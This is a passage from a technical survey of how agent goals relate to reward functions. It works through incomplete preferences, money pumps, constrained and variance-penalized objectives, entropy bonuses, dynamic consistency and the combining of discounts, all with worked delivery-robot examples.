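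The set U is not unique. Adding a weighted sum of privacy and safety with nonnegative weights changes nothing, because the sum agrees with privacy and safety whenever they rank two lotteries the same way. Replacing the two utilities with sums that give positive weight to both does change the ranking. Suppose one member of the committee gives privacy a weight of 60% and safety 40%, and the other reverses the weights. A+ then scores 7.4 and 5.6, against 5.2 and 6.8 for B, so the two are still unranked. But if A's privacy rose to 15, its scores would be 9.8 and 7.2, and she would prefer it to B. With the original utilities, no gain in privacy could make up for A's lower safety.

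The owner prefers the coin toss to C, yet she prefers neither of its possible results to C. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proposes an axiom that rules this out. It requires that anyone who prefers one lottery to another also prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. Lederman proves that this axiom conflicts with independence when preferences are incomplete and there are enough different outcomes. A defender of independence can answer that the coin toss is better on average by both of the owner's standards. Those who find Lederman's axiom more convincing must give up independence as well as completeness.

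### A set of rewards

Bowling and colleagues mention that other sets of axioms simply leave completeness out. Their own fifth axiom still works without it. Temporal γ-indifference says that the owner is indifferent between certain pairs of lotteries, and with a set of utilities this means that the lotteries tie on every one of them. The proof of the Markov reward theorem therefore applies to each utility separately. Once each is set to 0 for the empty history, the result is

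uᵢ(t·h) = rᵢ(t) + γ(t)uᵢ(h).

Each utility has its own reward, but they all share one discount, because the axiom names a single γ(t) for each transition.

Memorylessness is less strict because it lets each utility have its own positive discount. Putting the same transition in front of two lotteries doesn't change which one either utility favours, so the ranking is still memoryless. The goal is then a set of reward and discount pairs. An owner might discount safety by a factor of 0.9 per step but not discount privacy at all, since leaked footage does as much harm next year as today.

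### Which results about policies survive

Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, study how far the expected utility axioms can be weakened while still guaranteeing an optimal policy. They show that in environments with a fixed number of steps and finitely many observations and actions, a deterministic optimal policy exists if the ranking is complete, transitive and *consistent*, meaning that mixing the same third lottery into two others never reverses a weak preference. The theorem doesn't require continuity, so it also covers goals that give one objective absolute priority over another.

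The proof needs completeness because it works backwards from the last step and, at each history, picks an action at least as good as all the others. If the only actions lead to A and B, which cannot be ranked, no such action exists. But completeness and transitivity are not enough by themselves. Colaço Carr and colleagues describe a ranking in which using a certain action makes a lottery better if the lottery is certain to begin in a particular way, and worse otherwise. The best plan at the start avoids the action, but if the history begins in that way, the best plan from then on uses it.

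Without completeness, one can still look for an *undominated* policy, one to which no other policy is preferred. The owner can find one by maximizing a weighted sum of privacy and safety, with any positive weights. If another policy were at least as good on both and better on one, its weighted sum would be higher. *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2002), an early version of the paper by Dubra and colleagues, notes that maximizing Aumann's single utility likewise yields an undominated option, but not all of them.

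When the rewards share a discount, their weighted sum is also a Markov reward. In a finite Markov decision process with a constant discount below 1, some undominated policy is therefore deterministic and depends only on the current state. With different discounts, the relative weights change over time. If privacy is undiscounted and safety has a discount of 0.9, equal weights at the start become 1 to 0.35 after ten steps, so the policy that maximizes the original sum may have to depend on the time step as well as the state.

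If the robot can randomize, every undominated policy in such a process is optimal for some pair of positive weights. If it can't, some undominated policies may not be optimal for any weights. Suppose the robot must choose A, B or C with certainty. C is undominated, but it isn't optimal for any weights, because when the weights add up to 1, C scores 5 and at least one of A and B scores 6 or more.

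Planning backwards one state at a time also becomes unreliable. Let B+ be B with the old footage deleted, worth (3, 10), and suppose a fair coin decides which choice the robot faces. After heads it chooses between A+ and B, and after tails between B+ and A. The owner doesn't rank the days in either pair, so neither choice has a dominated option. But always choosing the day with the deletion averages (7, 6), which dominates the (6, 6) average from always choosing the day without it.

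Philosophers call this kind of case *opaque sweetening*, and disagree about whether one must prefer the first policy. However the coin lands, the owner does not prefer the first policy's day to the second's, but *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that she must still prefer the first policy, because it gives her the same chances of better outcomes. Ranking the policies by a set of utilities also puts the first one higher.

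*Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives* (2025) avoids sets of utilities because they are hard to compute. Instead, it gives rank 0 to the outcomes that no other outcome beats, rank 1 to those that are unbeaten once the first group is removed, and so on. Among the owner's four days, A+, B and C have rank 0 and A has rank 1. B ranks better than A even though she doesn't prefer it, so ranks can't replace the utilities, but they are enough to find undominated strategies.

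*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) lets people answer that two options are incomparable and learns a reward with several components from their answers. Standard multi-objective methods can then find a policy. Computing the smallest number of components that fits a finite partial ranking is NP-hard, so an algorithm may have to use more components than necessary.

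### Can gaps lead an agent to a worse outcome?

A common argument for completeness is that an agent with gaps in its ranking can make itself worse off. Suppose the robot has the owner's preferences and plans to carry out A+. Someone offers it B instead, and it may accept because it cannot rank B against A+. Someone then offers it A in place of B, and it may accept again because it cannot rank those two either. It ends up with A when it could have kept A+, which it prefers. If it had been indifferent between A and B, it would have preferred A+ to B and refused the first offer.

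A sequence of trades like this is called a *money pump*. In his 2023 essay *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley says Chang suggested this one in 1997. He also notes that the money pumps in Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book, which defend the other three expected utility axioms, all assume completeness. Those arguments therefore lose a premise if the argument for completeness fails.

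Thornley replies that the robot's preferences don't force it to accept both offers. It can follow the rule of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Since it turned down A+, it cannot take A, so it keeps B.

Thornley argues that the rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that strict preferences are transitive and the agent can foresee its later choices. Suppose the agent turned down X to reach a choice between Y and Z, where Y is worse than X. The rule forbids Y, so the agent must take Z. This would go against its preferences only if Z were worse than Y. But then Z would also be worse than X by transitivity, and an agent that looked ahead would have kept X because both later options were worse.

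The rule requires memory. A robot that has passed up A+ must refuse to exchange B for A, whereas one that started with B may accept, even if both are now in the same state. Their preferences can still be memoryless, since neither robot ranks A against B, but their behaviour depends on the past unless the state records the options they have turned down. Because a robot's preferences leave the choice between A and B open, it can use the past to settle that choice without doing worse by its own standards. This is a reply to critics who might object that A+ shouldn't affect the choice once it is no longer available.

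John Wentworth and David Lorell disagree that gaps are harmless. Their essay *Why Not Subagents?* describes an agent that won't exchange anchovy pizza for mushroom pizza, or mushroom for anchovy. Wentworth once saw nothing wrong with such preferences, but now argues that they lead to a dominated strategy. The dispute matters in practice because Thornley has proposed using gaps to design an AI agent that remains willing to be shut down.

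The opaque sweetening case supports part of their worry. Thornley's rule doesn't exclude the dominated policy there, because the robot turns nothing down before the coin toss. To avoid that policy, the robot has to compare whole plans in advance and stick to one. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a reply to Wentworth and Lorell, proposes a rule of this kind. Among the plans that are acceptable now, the agent picks one that none of the others dominated earlier. The essay proves that planning backwards with this rule avoids dominated plans, including when chance events intervene.

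It also considers whether an agent that follows such a rule for long enough will end up behaving as if its ranking were complete. For example, if a mule can't rank a bale of hay and a bucket of water, its destination is predictable once it starts walking towards the hay, but it could just as well have chosen the water. The essay concludes that following the rule doesn't make an agent that knows all its future choices act as if it had filled any gaps in its ranking. An agent that meets options it hadn't foreseen may come to act as if it had filled some gaps, but the essay proves that there are always some options for which it never does.

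## Goals that violate independence: constraints, risk and deliberate randomness

Independence requires that a preference for A over B still hold when one mixes the same third lottery into both. That is reasonable if each possible history contributes its own value to a lottery, whatever else might have happened. But some goals, such as keeping an average within a limit or keeping the results close together, concern the lottery as a whole.

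### Limits on an average

Suppose a licence limits the delivery robot's average noise. The robot's owner wants as many deliveries as possible on average within that limit. Let r1 be the average number of deliveries and r2 the margin by which the average noise falls below the limit. She prefers any lottery with r2 of at least 0 to any lottery with a negative r2.

| Lottery | r1 (deliveries) | r2 (margin) |
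|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 3 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 1 |
| Even chance of A or C | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Even chance of B or C | 1.5 | 0 |

She prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. But both mixtures with C stay within the limit, and the mixture with B has more deliveries, so her preference reverses.

Her goal also violates continuity. She prefers (2, 0) to (1, 0), and (1, 0) to (5, −1), so continuity requires some mixture of (2, 0) and (5, −1) to be exactly as good as (1, 0). No such mixture exists. Any chance of (5, −1) pushes the average over the limit and makes the mixture worse than (1, 0). With no chance of it, the mixture is (2, 0), which is better than (1, 0). Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to argue that constrained goals don't always fit their definition of a goal.

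The other two axioms can still hold. In Skalse and Abate's version, a lottery that breaks the limit ranks higher the closer it comes to meeting it, so the ranking is complete and transitive.

A goal can also violate independence without reversing any preference. Colaço Carr and colleagues describe a ranking that orders lotteries with no risk of disaster by their average utility. It places all other lotteries below these and orders them only by the size of the risk. An owner with this ranking may prefer a delivery to a wait, but if each comes with a 10% chance of disaster, she finds them equally good. Mixing in the disaster turns her preference into a tie. No reward can express her goal, even one that depends on the whole past. But Colaço Carr and colleagues' existence theorem requires only that mixing never reverse a weak preference, so she still has a deterministic optimal policy when the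 number of steps is fixed. The theorem doesn't cover the owner with the noise limit.

### Why a price on noise is not enough

The owner could try to replace the limit with a penalty by giving the robot the single reward r1 + λr2, where λ is the penalty per unit of noise. Szepesvári (2020) uses a two-state example in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* to show why this can fail.

Suppose an agent starts on the left with probability 0.8 and on the right with probability 0.2, and only its first step counts. On the right it has one action, which earns 1 on both the main reward and a second reward. On the left it can stay, which earns 0 on both, or move right, which earns 1 on the main reward and −1 on the second. The second reward must average at least 0. If the agent moves from the left with probability q, the second reward averages 0.2 − 0.8q, so q can be at most 0.25. The best policy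 therefore moves on a quarter of the starts on the left, and averages 0.4 on the main reward. Always staying averages only 0.2 on the main reward, and always moving breaks the constraint.

Under the merged reward, moving from the left earns 1 − λ and staying earns 0. The agent always moves if λ is below 1 and always stays if λ is above 1. If λ is 1, all policies tie, including the one that always moves. No other reward for the two actions does better, since a mixture never earns more than both of its components.

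Szepesvári calls the belief that the right constraint weight λ is enough the "scalarization fallacy", and compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays at random, every strategy has the same average result, but only random play is safe if the opponent can adapt. Likewise, λ must be free to adapt. He describes an algorithm that raises λ when the policy breaks the constraint and lowers it when there is room to spare, while the policy improves in small steps under the current λ. In a simulation with one state and two actions, the policy converged when λ adjusted faster than the policy, but kept swinging between the two extremes when the policy adjusted faster. Nearly all the papers he knew of that used two speeds had the policy adjust faster.

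*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to goals that are convex functions of how often the agent takes each action in each state. These include satisfying constraints, imitating an expert, and exploring all states evenly. No fixed Markov reward can express such goals in general, but one can recast them as a game between the agent and a second player who keeps changing the reward.

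Randomizing is a practical drawback because a website or a car that chooses its actions at random is hard to justify. However, with n constraints, some optimal policy randomizes in at most n states. Linear programming solves the problem efficiently when randomizing is allowed. If the policy must be deterministic and depend only on the state, even finding out whether any such policy meets the constraints is NP-hard.

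Skalse and Abate require a single Markov reward to rank all policies in an environment the same way a goal with several rewards does, which is stricter than requiring the same best policy. They prove that this is possible only if a weighted sum of the original rewards gives the same ranking. A goal with a constraint fails this test except in trivial cases, such as when every policy satisfies the constraint.

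### Penalties for variance

Another owner scores each lottery over payoffs by its average minus its variance (the average squared distance from the average). A sure 0 scores 0. An even chance of 0 or 3 has an average of 1.5 and a variance of 2.25, so it scores −0.75, and she prefers the sure 0.

Mixing each option half and half with a sure 3 reverses her preference. The first option becomes an even chance of 0 or 3, which scores −0.75. The second becomes a three-quarters chance of 3, with an average of 2.25 and a variance of 1.6875, so it scores 0.5625.

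One can object to this scoring rule without appealing to independence, because the owner turns down a gamble that can't turn out worse than the guaranteed 0. If variance is given a smaller weight, the same problem arises at larger stakes.

Risk aversion alone doesn't violate independence. The owner who prefers ten certain parcels to an even chance of none or 21 satisfies all four expected utility axioms. A goal that depends on variance can violate independence, because variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, and that second term is not an average over histories, as expected utility requires.

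Skalse and Abate's theorem about constant discounts rules out exponential, logarithmic and quadratic utilities of a return. These all satisfy independence, so the obstacle here is the restricted form of reward, not a violation of independence. The theorem covers comparisons between all sequences of states and actions, including ones that are impossible in a given environment. In an environment shaped like a tree, each state reveals the path that led to it, so a suitable reward can exist. But the designer would have to know the environment in detail, and the reward might not work in another one.

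Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure of a variance-penalized goal to their fifth axiom, and propose to repair it by enlarging the state. In their example, the agent first receives a random payoff and then chooses between two payoffs. With payoffs of 0 and 3, the four deterministic policies score as follows:

| Choice after 0 | Choice after 3 | Possible totals | Average minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|
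| 3 | 0 | 3 only | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 or 6 | 2.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 or 3 | −0.75 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 or 6 | −6 |

The best policy takes the opposite of the first payoff. A Markov reward can single out this policy only if the second transition records the first payoff, in which case a reward of 1 for choosing the opposite is enough.

This repair reproduces the best policy, but in general not the ranking of all policies. Consider a single step in which the agent takes 3 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The score is 3p − 9p(1 − p), which is 0 at p = 0, −0.75 at p = ½ and 0.5625 at p = ¾. Under any reward, the expected reward steadily rises with p, falls or stays constant, so p = ½ can't be worse than both of the others. Enlarging the state doesn't help, because the agent has no past to record and the goal still violates independence.

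The repaired reward also depends on the environment. If the first payoff is always 3, the owner wants the agent to take another 3, for a certain total of 6. But the reward for choosing the opposite makes the agent take 0. Her preference after a 3 depends on whether the first payoff could have been 0.

None of this matters to someone who needs only the best policy in a known environment. Skalse and Abate reply that designers can rarely find the best policy in complex problems such as robotics, so a reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

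### Randomness as part of the goal

The agent in the constrained problem randomizes only to meet its limit. Many reinforcement learning algorithms instead reward randomness directly with a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable the agent's choice is. The agent then follows a *Boltzmann policy*, which chooses an action of value q with probability proportional to e^(βq). A larger β makes the agent favour better actions more strongly.

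Suppose β is 1 and three actions have values of 2, 1 and 0. The agent chooses them with probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Their average value is 1.58 and the entropy is 0.83, so this mixture is worth 2.41, more than the best action's 2. This violates independence, under which a mixture can't be better than its best component.

Pitis's *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (July 2026) resolves the conflict by distinguishing chance from choice. It applies the expected utility axioms only to lotteries over deterministic plans, where all randomness comes from the environment or from an outside draw between plans. Together with dynamic consistency, these axioms still imply rewards and discounts that depend on the state and action, as in the 2019 theorem. Two further axioms, each with one part about the policy and one about value, determine the value of a randomizing policy, which the first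 axioms leave open.

*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires that the ratio between two actions' probabilities depend only on the difference in their values, and that an action's probability depend only on how much value the agent would lose without that action. *Monotonicity* requires that better actions have higher probabilities and that improving an action never lower the value of the choice.

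If there are at least three actions, these axioms hold if and only if the agent follows a Boltzmann policy and values each choice at the average plus 1/β times the entropy. The first requirement produces the exponential. Let ψ(d) be the ratio of the probabilities of two actions whose values differ by d. The probability ratio between the first and third actions is the product of the ratios between neighbours, so ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂). The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials. The second requirement fixes the entropy bonus. In the example, losing the third action would reduce the value of the choice by −ln(1 − 0.09), or about 0.094. The same formula holds for every action.

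The restriction on independence lets a designer derive her rewards from expected utility and still use an entropy bonus without contradicting herself. But her goal is then no longer a ranking of lotteries over histories. Suppose two roads are equally good and the robot takes each half the time. If a coin toss in the environment decides the road, the bonus is zero. If the robot's own policy randomizes, the bonus is 0.69/β, even though every history has the same probability in both cases. Bowling and colleagues assume that policies that give every history the same probability are equally good.

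Pitis interprets the bonus as the value of being able to choose, since an agent that does its own randomizing could still do something else. He assumes this value rather than deriving it. The formula also overvalues near-duplicates. Given eleven equally good replies, ten of which paraphrase one another, a Boltzmann policy chooses a paraphrase 91% of the time. With β = 1, the bonus over a single reply is 2.40, but it would be only 0.69 for two genuinely different replies.

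The randomness also doesn't increase the return in a known environment. Pitis proves that when discounts are below 1, the expected return without the bonus never falls as β rises. A discount above 1 can cause a worse problem, because a Boltzmann policy gives every action some probability. In one example, a safe action has a reward of 10 and a discount of 0.5, while a risky one has a reward of −25 and a discount of 2. The best deterministic policy always takes the safe action and has a value of 20. But if β is below about 0.38, the recursion with the bonus has no finite solution. Horizon continuity excludes this case, because it applies even to an agent that always takes the risky action.

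### Plans that change midway

A strong argument for independence is that people who violate it may abandon their own plans. Suppose a coin toss decides the noise-limited robot's day. Tails gives it the quiet day C, and heads leaves a choice between A and B. Before the toss, the owner prefers the plan with B because it averages 1.5 deliveries within the limit, while the plan with A averages 0.5. If the coin lands heads, B breaks the limit, so she switches to A and carries out the plan she ranked lower before the toss.

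The owner who penalizes variance does the same. Suppose a coin toss pays her 3 on heads, and on tails lets her choose between a sure 0 and an even chance of 0 or 3. Before the toss, she plans to take the gamble if the coin lands tails, but when it does, she refuses.

Bowling and colleagues formulate a condition called *sequential consistency* that excludes such reversals. It applies to any lottery in which a history h might occur and the owner can choose in advance whether A or B would follow it. She must prefer A in advance if and only if she prefers h·A to h·B once h is certain. Independence implies this because the two plans differ only in what follows h, and one can remove the outcomes they share. Bowling and colleagues find sequential consistency much harder to reject than independence, since what serves a goal after some history shouldn't depend on histories that didn't occur. *Dynamic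 consistency and decision making under vacuous belief* (2012) uses the same name for another property, which lets one evaluate a decision tree backwards from its last choices.

One reply is that the owner should keep to her plan. The philosopher Edward McClennen described dynamic consistency as "consistency between planned choice and actual choice", and the owner can achieve it by choosing B after heads because she planned to. The economist Mark Machina argued similarly in 1989 that someone who rejects independence has no reason to ignore the risks she has already run when she evaluates the rest of a plan.

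To follow the plan, the robot must remember the coin toss. If it faces the choice between A and B with no coin toss beforehand, it should choose A. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) describes a similar pair of decision trees, in which a person who follows the best plan in one tree must depart from it in the other.

Whether a past that didn't happen should matter depends on what the limit is for. If the licence covers a fleet of a thousand robots, each with its own coin toss, about five hundred will have a quiet day, so the others can be noisy without breaking the fleet's limit. But if the owner has one robot that runs for one day, and its coin lands heads, the neighbours hear only the noise.

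A second reply is to judge whole policies from the start rather than rank what remains of them midway. Constrained problems usually take this form, with a fixed distribution of starting states and a policy chosen once. In Szepesvári's example, the best policy moves from the left a quarter of the time and needs no memory. An agent that solved the problem again once on the left would always stay. Judging whole policies avoids the contradiction but gives no guidance to an owner who has to replan midway, for instance because the robot has learned that a road is closed.

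Pitis takes an intermediate position. He describes independence as the irrelevance of unrealized alternatives, but he doubts that it holds for histories, so he applies it to prospects instead. This change doesn't accommodate the preferences of the owner who has the noise limit. Even if A, B and C are prospects, she prefers A to B but reverses that preference when each is mixed with C.

Some goals concern what could happen, whether or not it does. Skalse and Abate discuss the goal that an agent always be *able* to return to its starting state. In a known environment, a designer can express this by penalizing every state from which the agent cannot return, but no single reward function expresses it in every environment.

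## Goals that depend on the past or change with time

Many ordinary goals depend on what has already happened. If a robot has to inspect every room once, it gains nothing from inspecting a room again. A robot that must share its deliveries fairly between two streets should favour the street that has had fewer. A robot that has promised to visit a customer should do so even when another customer would normally come first. All three goals violate memorylessness, because putting the same transition before two lotteries can change their ranking.

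### Adding one bit to the state

Suppose a visit to Ann is worth 3 to the robot's owner, a visit to Ben is worth 5, and the robot has time for only one. She prefers "Ben" to "Ann". But a broken promise subtracts 4, so if the robot has first promised to visit Ann, she prefers "promise, Ann" to "promise, Ben", by 3 to 1. No Markov reward can produce both preferences, because a discount for the promise can shrink Ben's advantage but can't reverse it.

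The owner can fix the problem by adding to the state a bit that is 1 while a promise to Ann is outstanding and 0 otherwise. A visit to Ann always earns 3. A visit to Ben earns 5 if the bit is 0 and 1 if the bit is 1. Nothing else about the past affects how she ranks the two visits, so her goal is memoryless on the enlarged state.

Other goals need more memory. Inspecting 20 rooms requires one bit of memory per room, which multiplies the number of states by 2^20, or about a million. Fair sharing requires a counter that tracks one street's lead over the other, and if the robot runs forever, that lead can be any whole number. Abel and Ho list formal languages for such goals. *Temporal logic* adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. In a *reward machine*, the reward depends on which of finitely many stages of a task the agent has reached. The promise bit amounts to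 a reward machine with two stages.

A goal that depends on the past often requires remembering only a running total. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires and colleagues add this total to the state and call it the *stock*. Suppose a robot should collect exactly three apples. Its stock starts at −3 and rises by 1 with each apple, and a final stock of c has a utility of −|c|, so the robot does best to finish at 0. The reward for each step is the change in this utility, so the first three apples earn 1 each and every further apple loses 1.

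If the stock starts at −2, the same robot collects two apples, so a designer doesn't need to train a separate agent for each number. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained a single agent to finish the video game Pong with various scores, and used the starting stock to set the target score.

With discounting, the designer must also divide the stock by γ after every step. If γ is 0.9, a step without an apple takes the stock from −3 to −3.33. An apple now counts for only 0.9 of what it did at the start, so the robot needs more apples.

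### Preferences that change as time passes

In these examples the owner never changes her mind about which complete histories are better, but people's preferences can change over time. For example, someone may prefer 110 dollars in 101 days to 100 dollars in 100 days, but on day 100 prefer 100 dollars at once to 110 dollars the next day. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, note that many people reverse their preference in this way over 30 days.

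A common model of the reversal is *hyperbolic discounting*, which multiplies the value of a payment d days away by 1/(1 + κd), where κ measures impatience. With κ = 0.2, the larger payment is worth 110/21.2 = 5.19 today and the smaller one is worth 100/21 = 4.76. On day 95 both are worth 50. After that the smaller payment is worth more, and on day 100 it is worth 100 while the larger one is worth 91.67.

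Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three conditions that are easy to confuse:

- Stationarity requires that, on any given day, moving both payments by the same number of days not change how she ranks them.
- Dynamic consistency, which Halevy calls time consistency, requires that her ranking of two payments on fixed dates not change from one day to another.
- *Time invariance* requires that her ranking depend only on how far away the payments are, and not on today's date.

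Any two of these conditions imply the third. For example, suppose her preferences are stationary and time invariant, and today she prefers 110 dollars in 101 days to 100 dollars in 100 days. By time invariance, on day 100 she has the same preference about payments 101 and 100 days later. By stationarity, she keeps that preference if both payments move 100 days closer, so on day 100 she waits for the 110 dollars.

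Someone who reverses her preference must therefore violate stationarity or time invariance, but the reversal alone doesn't show which. A hyperbolic discounter violates stationarity. Another person's preferences might be stationary on each day but not time invariant. For example, she might discount by a constant factor of 0.95 per day now, but 0.85 per day on day 100 because she is then short of cash. Now, she prefers the later payment because she considers it equivalent to 104.5 dollars on the date of the earlier payment, which is only 100. On day 100, she considers it equivalent to only 93.5 dollars, so she prefers the earlier payment.

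Halevy tested all three conditions on students at the University of British Columbia. They chose between 100 dollars and amounts from 99 to 110 dollars a week later. They did this once for immediate payment and once for payment in four weeks, and after four weeks they chose again. The 117 students in the main analysis divided as follows:

| Conditions satisfied | Students |
|---|---|
| All three | 41 |
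| Stationarity only | 25 |
| Dynamic consistency only | 15 |
| Time invariance only | 12 |
| None | 24 |

Nobody can satisfy exactly two of the properties. Of the 61 inconsistent students, only 3 fit the usual explanation, a fixed bias towards immediate payment. Shortages of cash may account for some of the others. Of the 25 students who took every immediate payment in at least one list, only 4 satisfied time invariance. The counts depend on how near-ties are treated. Ignoring differences of one dollar raises the share of consistent students from 48% to 60%.

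### Discounting by calendar date

A person can violate stationarity without changing her mind. Suppose she gives a payment on day t a weight of 1/t², whatever today's date is. On day 1 she prefers 100 dollars at once to 110 dollars on day 2, because day 2 has only a quarter of the weight of day 1. She also prefers 110 dollars on day 101 to 100 dollars on day 100, because day 101 has 98% of the weight of day 100. Her preference reverses when both payments are delayed by 99 days, which violates stationarity. But the weights don't change as time passes, so on day 100 she still prefers to wait.

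*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) recommends this *power discounting* for artificial agents because it is consistent and the agent looks further ahead as it ages. With weights of 1/t², about half the remaining weight falls within the next 100 days on day 100, and within the next 1,000 days on day 1,000.

The essay *Time consistency and stationarity* argues that dynamic consistency has some intuitive appeal, whereas stationarity has none. In its example, a person's preferences about having wine on day 10 violate stationarity, but she never disagrees with her future self about whether to have wine that day.

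Lattimore and Hutter characterize all consistent discounting. They let the weight an agent gives to a reward depend on both the agent's age and the time of the reward. The agent is consistent in every environment if and only if, at every age k, its weights for times from k onwards are a positive multiple of its original weights for those times. If the weights are proportional, aging multiplies the value of every remaining plan by the same number, so the ranking doesn't change. Conversely, if two rewards at different times are equally good by the agent's original weights, a consistent agent must still find them equally good later, so the ratio between the two weights can't have changed.

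If the weights also depend only on the delay, as time invariance requires, each weight must be the same fraction of the one before. So discounting at a constant rate is the only kind that is both consistent and time invariant, as Robert Strotz showed in 1955.

Inconsistent discounting can make an agent put off a reward forever. Suppose an agent receives 1/2 if it stops at once, 2/3 if it stops after one step, 3/4 after two, and so on. If it counts the current step and the next one equally and ignores the rest, it always plans to stop on the next step, so it never stops and receives nothing. With a constant discount of 0.9, it stops after two steps, when the discounted reward peaks at 0.81 × 3/4, or about 0.61. Game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead also ignore everything beyond their horizon, but Lattimore and Hutter think serious harm is rare because most games don't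 reward delay like this. They also prove that small inconsistencies, such as rounding errors, reduce an agent's reward only slightly.

If the state includes the date, any consistent discounting by date fits the affine recursion. The discount for the step from t to t + 1 is the weight at t + 1 divided by the weight at t. For power discounting with weights 1/t², this is t²/(t + 1)². *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) uses a recursion of this kind to extend its results on a general-purpose learning agent beyond constant discounting. The extension covers only consistent weights that shrink faster than under a constant discount, so it excludes 1/t².

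A clock makes the hyperbolic discounter's current ranking memoryless, but on day 100 she has a different ranking, and no single reward can match both. A designer has to decide which ranking the agent should follow. Lattimore and Hutter use game theory to study what an agent should do if it knows that its discounting will change. For example, the agent may do better by committing itself in advance.

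### Combining goals with different discounts

Inconsistency can arise even when each of a person's goals has a constant discount. In an example from Pitis's 2023 paper, someone can work or play each day. Play has a reward of 0.5 and a discount of 0.5, while work has a reward of 0.3 and a discount of 0.9. She adds the two discounted totals:

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
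| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

She therefore plays today and plans to start working tomorrow. The next day she does the same calculation and plays again. She ends up always playing, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that no method of combining goals can satisfy all of the following conditions. The preferences for each goal and the combined preferences must satisfy the expected utility axioms and dynamic consistency, applied to prospects (a starting state together with a policy). Two lotteries that tie on every goal must also tie in the combined ranking (*Pareto indifference*). The method must work for any set of goals, including goals with different discounts, and every goal must affect the result.

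The proof starts from a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. Under the expected utility axioms and Pareto indifference, the combined value is a weighted sum w₁V₁ + w₂V₂, plus a constant. Take two plans that differ only after the next action. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the differences between their values on the two goals just after that action. Seen from before the action, each goal's own discount shrinks its difference, so the combined difference is

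w₁γ₁Δ₁ + w₂γ₂Δ₂.

The combined preference is also dynamically consistent, so it has its own discount γ, and the same difference must equal

γ(w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂).

If the plans tie on the first goal but not the second, then Δ₁ = 0 and γ must equal γ₂. If they tie only on the second, γ must equal γ₁. The two goals must therefore have the same discount.

The impossibility argument uses the same weights before and after the action, and Pitis avoids its conclusion by letting the weights depend on the past. Suppose two goals have discounts of 0.9 and 0.5 and both start with a weight of 1. Five steps later, the agent can choose one unit of the first good or three units of the second. Valued from the start, the first option is worth 0.9⁵ = 0.59 and the second 3 × 0.5⁵ = 0.09, so the agent should take the first. An agent that resets both weights to 1 at step 5 compares 1 with 3 and takes the second.

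To keep to the plan, the agent can store the weights in its state and multiply each by its goal's discount after every step. At step 5 the weights are 0.59 and 0.03, so the agent still prefers the first good. The state needs only one extra number per goal, and the reward is Markov on the enlarged state.

Pitis also divides both weights by the discount of the combined preference at each step. If that discount is 0.9, the weights at step 5 become 1 and 0.05, in the same ratio as before. The axioms don't determine this discount, and Pitis leaves open how to choose it. It doesn't affect choices after a given history, but it does affect comparisons between prospects with different pasts.

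Consistency is harder to defend when the goals belong to different people. Suppose a household robot serves Alice, whose discount factor is 0.9, and Bob, whose discount factor is 0.5. After five steps, the robot gives Alice's wishes about 19 times as much weight as Bob's, although Bob cares as much as ever about the present. In effect, the robot bases every later decision on the preferences Alice and Bob had on the first day.

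As a compromise, Pitis proposes *historical discounting*, which moves the stored weights part of the way back towards their original values at every step. In a variation on the work-and-play example, the person's tastes shift over ten steps until she enjoys playing only once every ten steps. A fully consistent agent plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.200 by the first day's standards. An agent that discounts its past weights by 2% per step plays once, works for 50 steps and then plays every ten steps, which is worth 3.198. In this example, leaving the distant future to later preferences therefore loses almost no value by the first day's standards. An agent that starts afresh at every step achieves only 2.635.

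Millner and Heal, in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, reach a similar conclusion about groups. A group's preferences can't be stationary unless one member dictates them, but they can be dynamically consistent if the group gives up time invariance. Storing the weights gives up time invariance because the weights then depend on how long ago the plan began. Millner and Heal argue that time invariance is often a poor standard for groups and a poor description of them. But they point out that when each member has a constant discount, the members' own choices don't determine whether the group should be consistent or time invariant.

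### Goals about endless runs

For some goals, no finite history can show whether the robot has succeeded or failed. Suppose the owner's only goal is for the robot to return to its base infinitely often. A robot that has returned a million times may never return again, and one that has never returned may still do so infinitely often. By contrast, a finite history can show that a robot has achieved the goal of delivering a parcel or failed at the goal of never crashing.

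Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a ranking of lotteries over finite histories, so the goal of returning infinitely often falls outside their framework. A ranking of lotteries over endless runs by their probability of success can represent this goal, and it satisfies the four expected utility axioms. This ranking is also memoryless, because adding a transition at the start of a run doesn't change whether the run contains infinitely many returns.

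The affine recursion therefore holds, but with a reward of 0 and a discount of 1 for every transition. It reduces to u(t·h) = u(h), and the rewards add up to 0 whether or not the run succeeds. The goal violates horizon continuity, the axiom that Pitis used in 2019 to connect finite and infinite plans. The utility is 0 if the robot keeps returning for n steps and then stops forever, however large n is, but 1 if it never stops.

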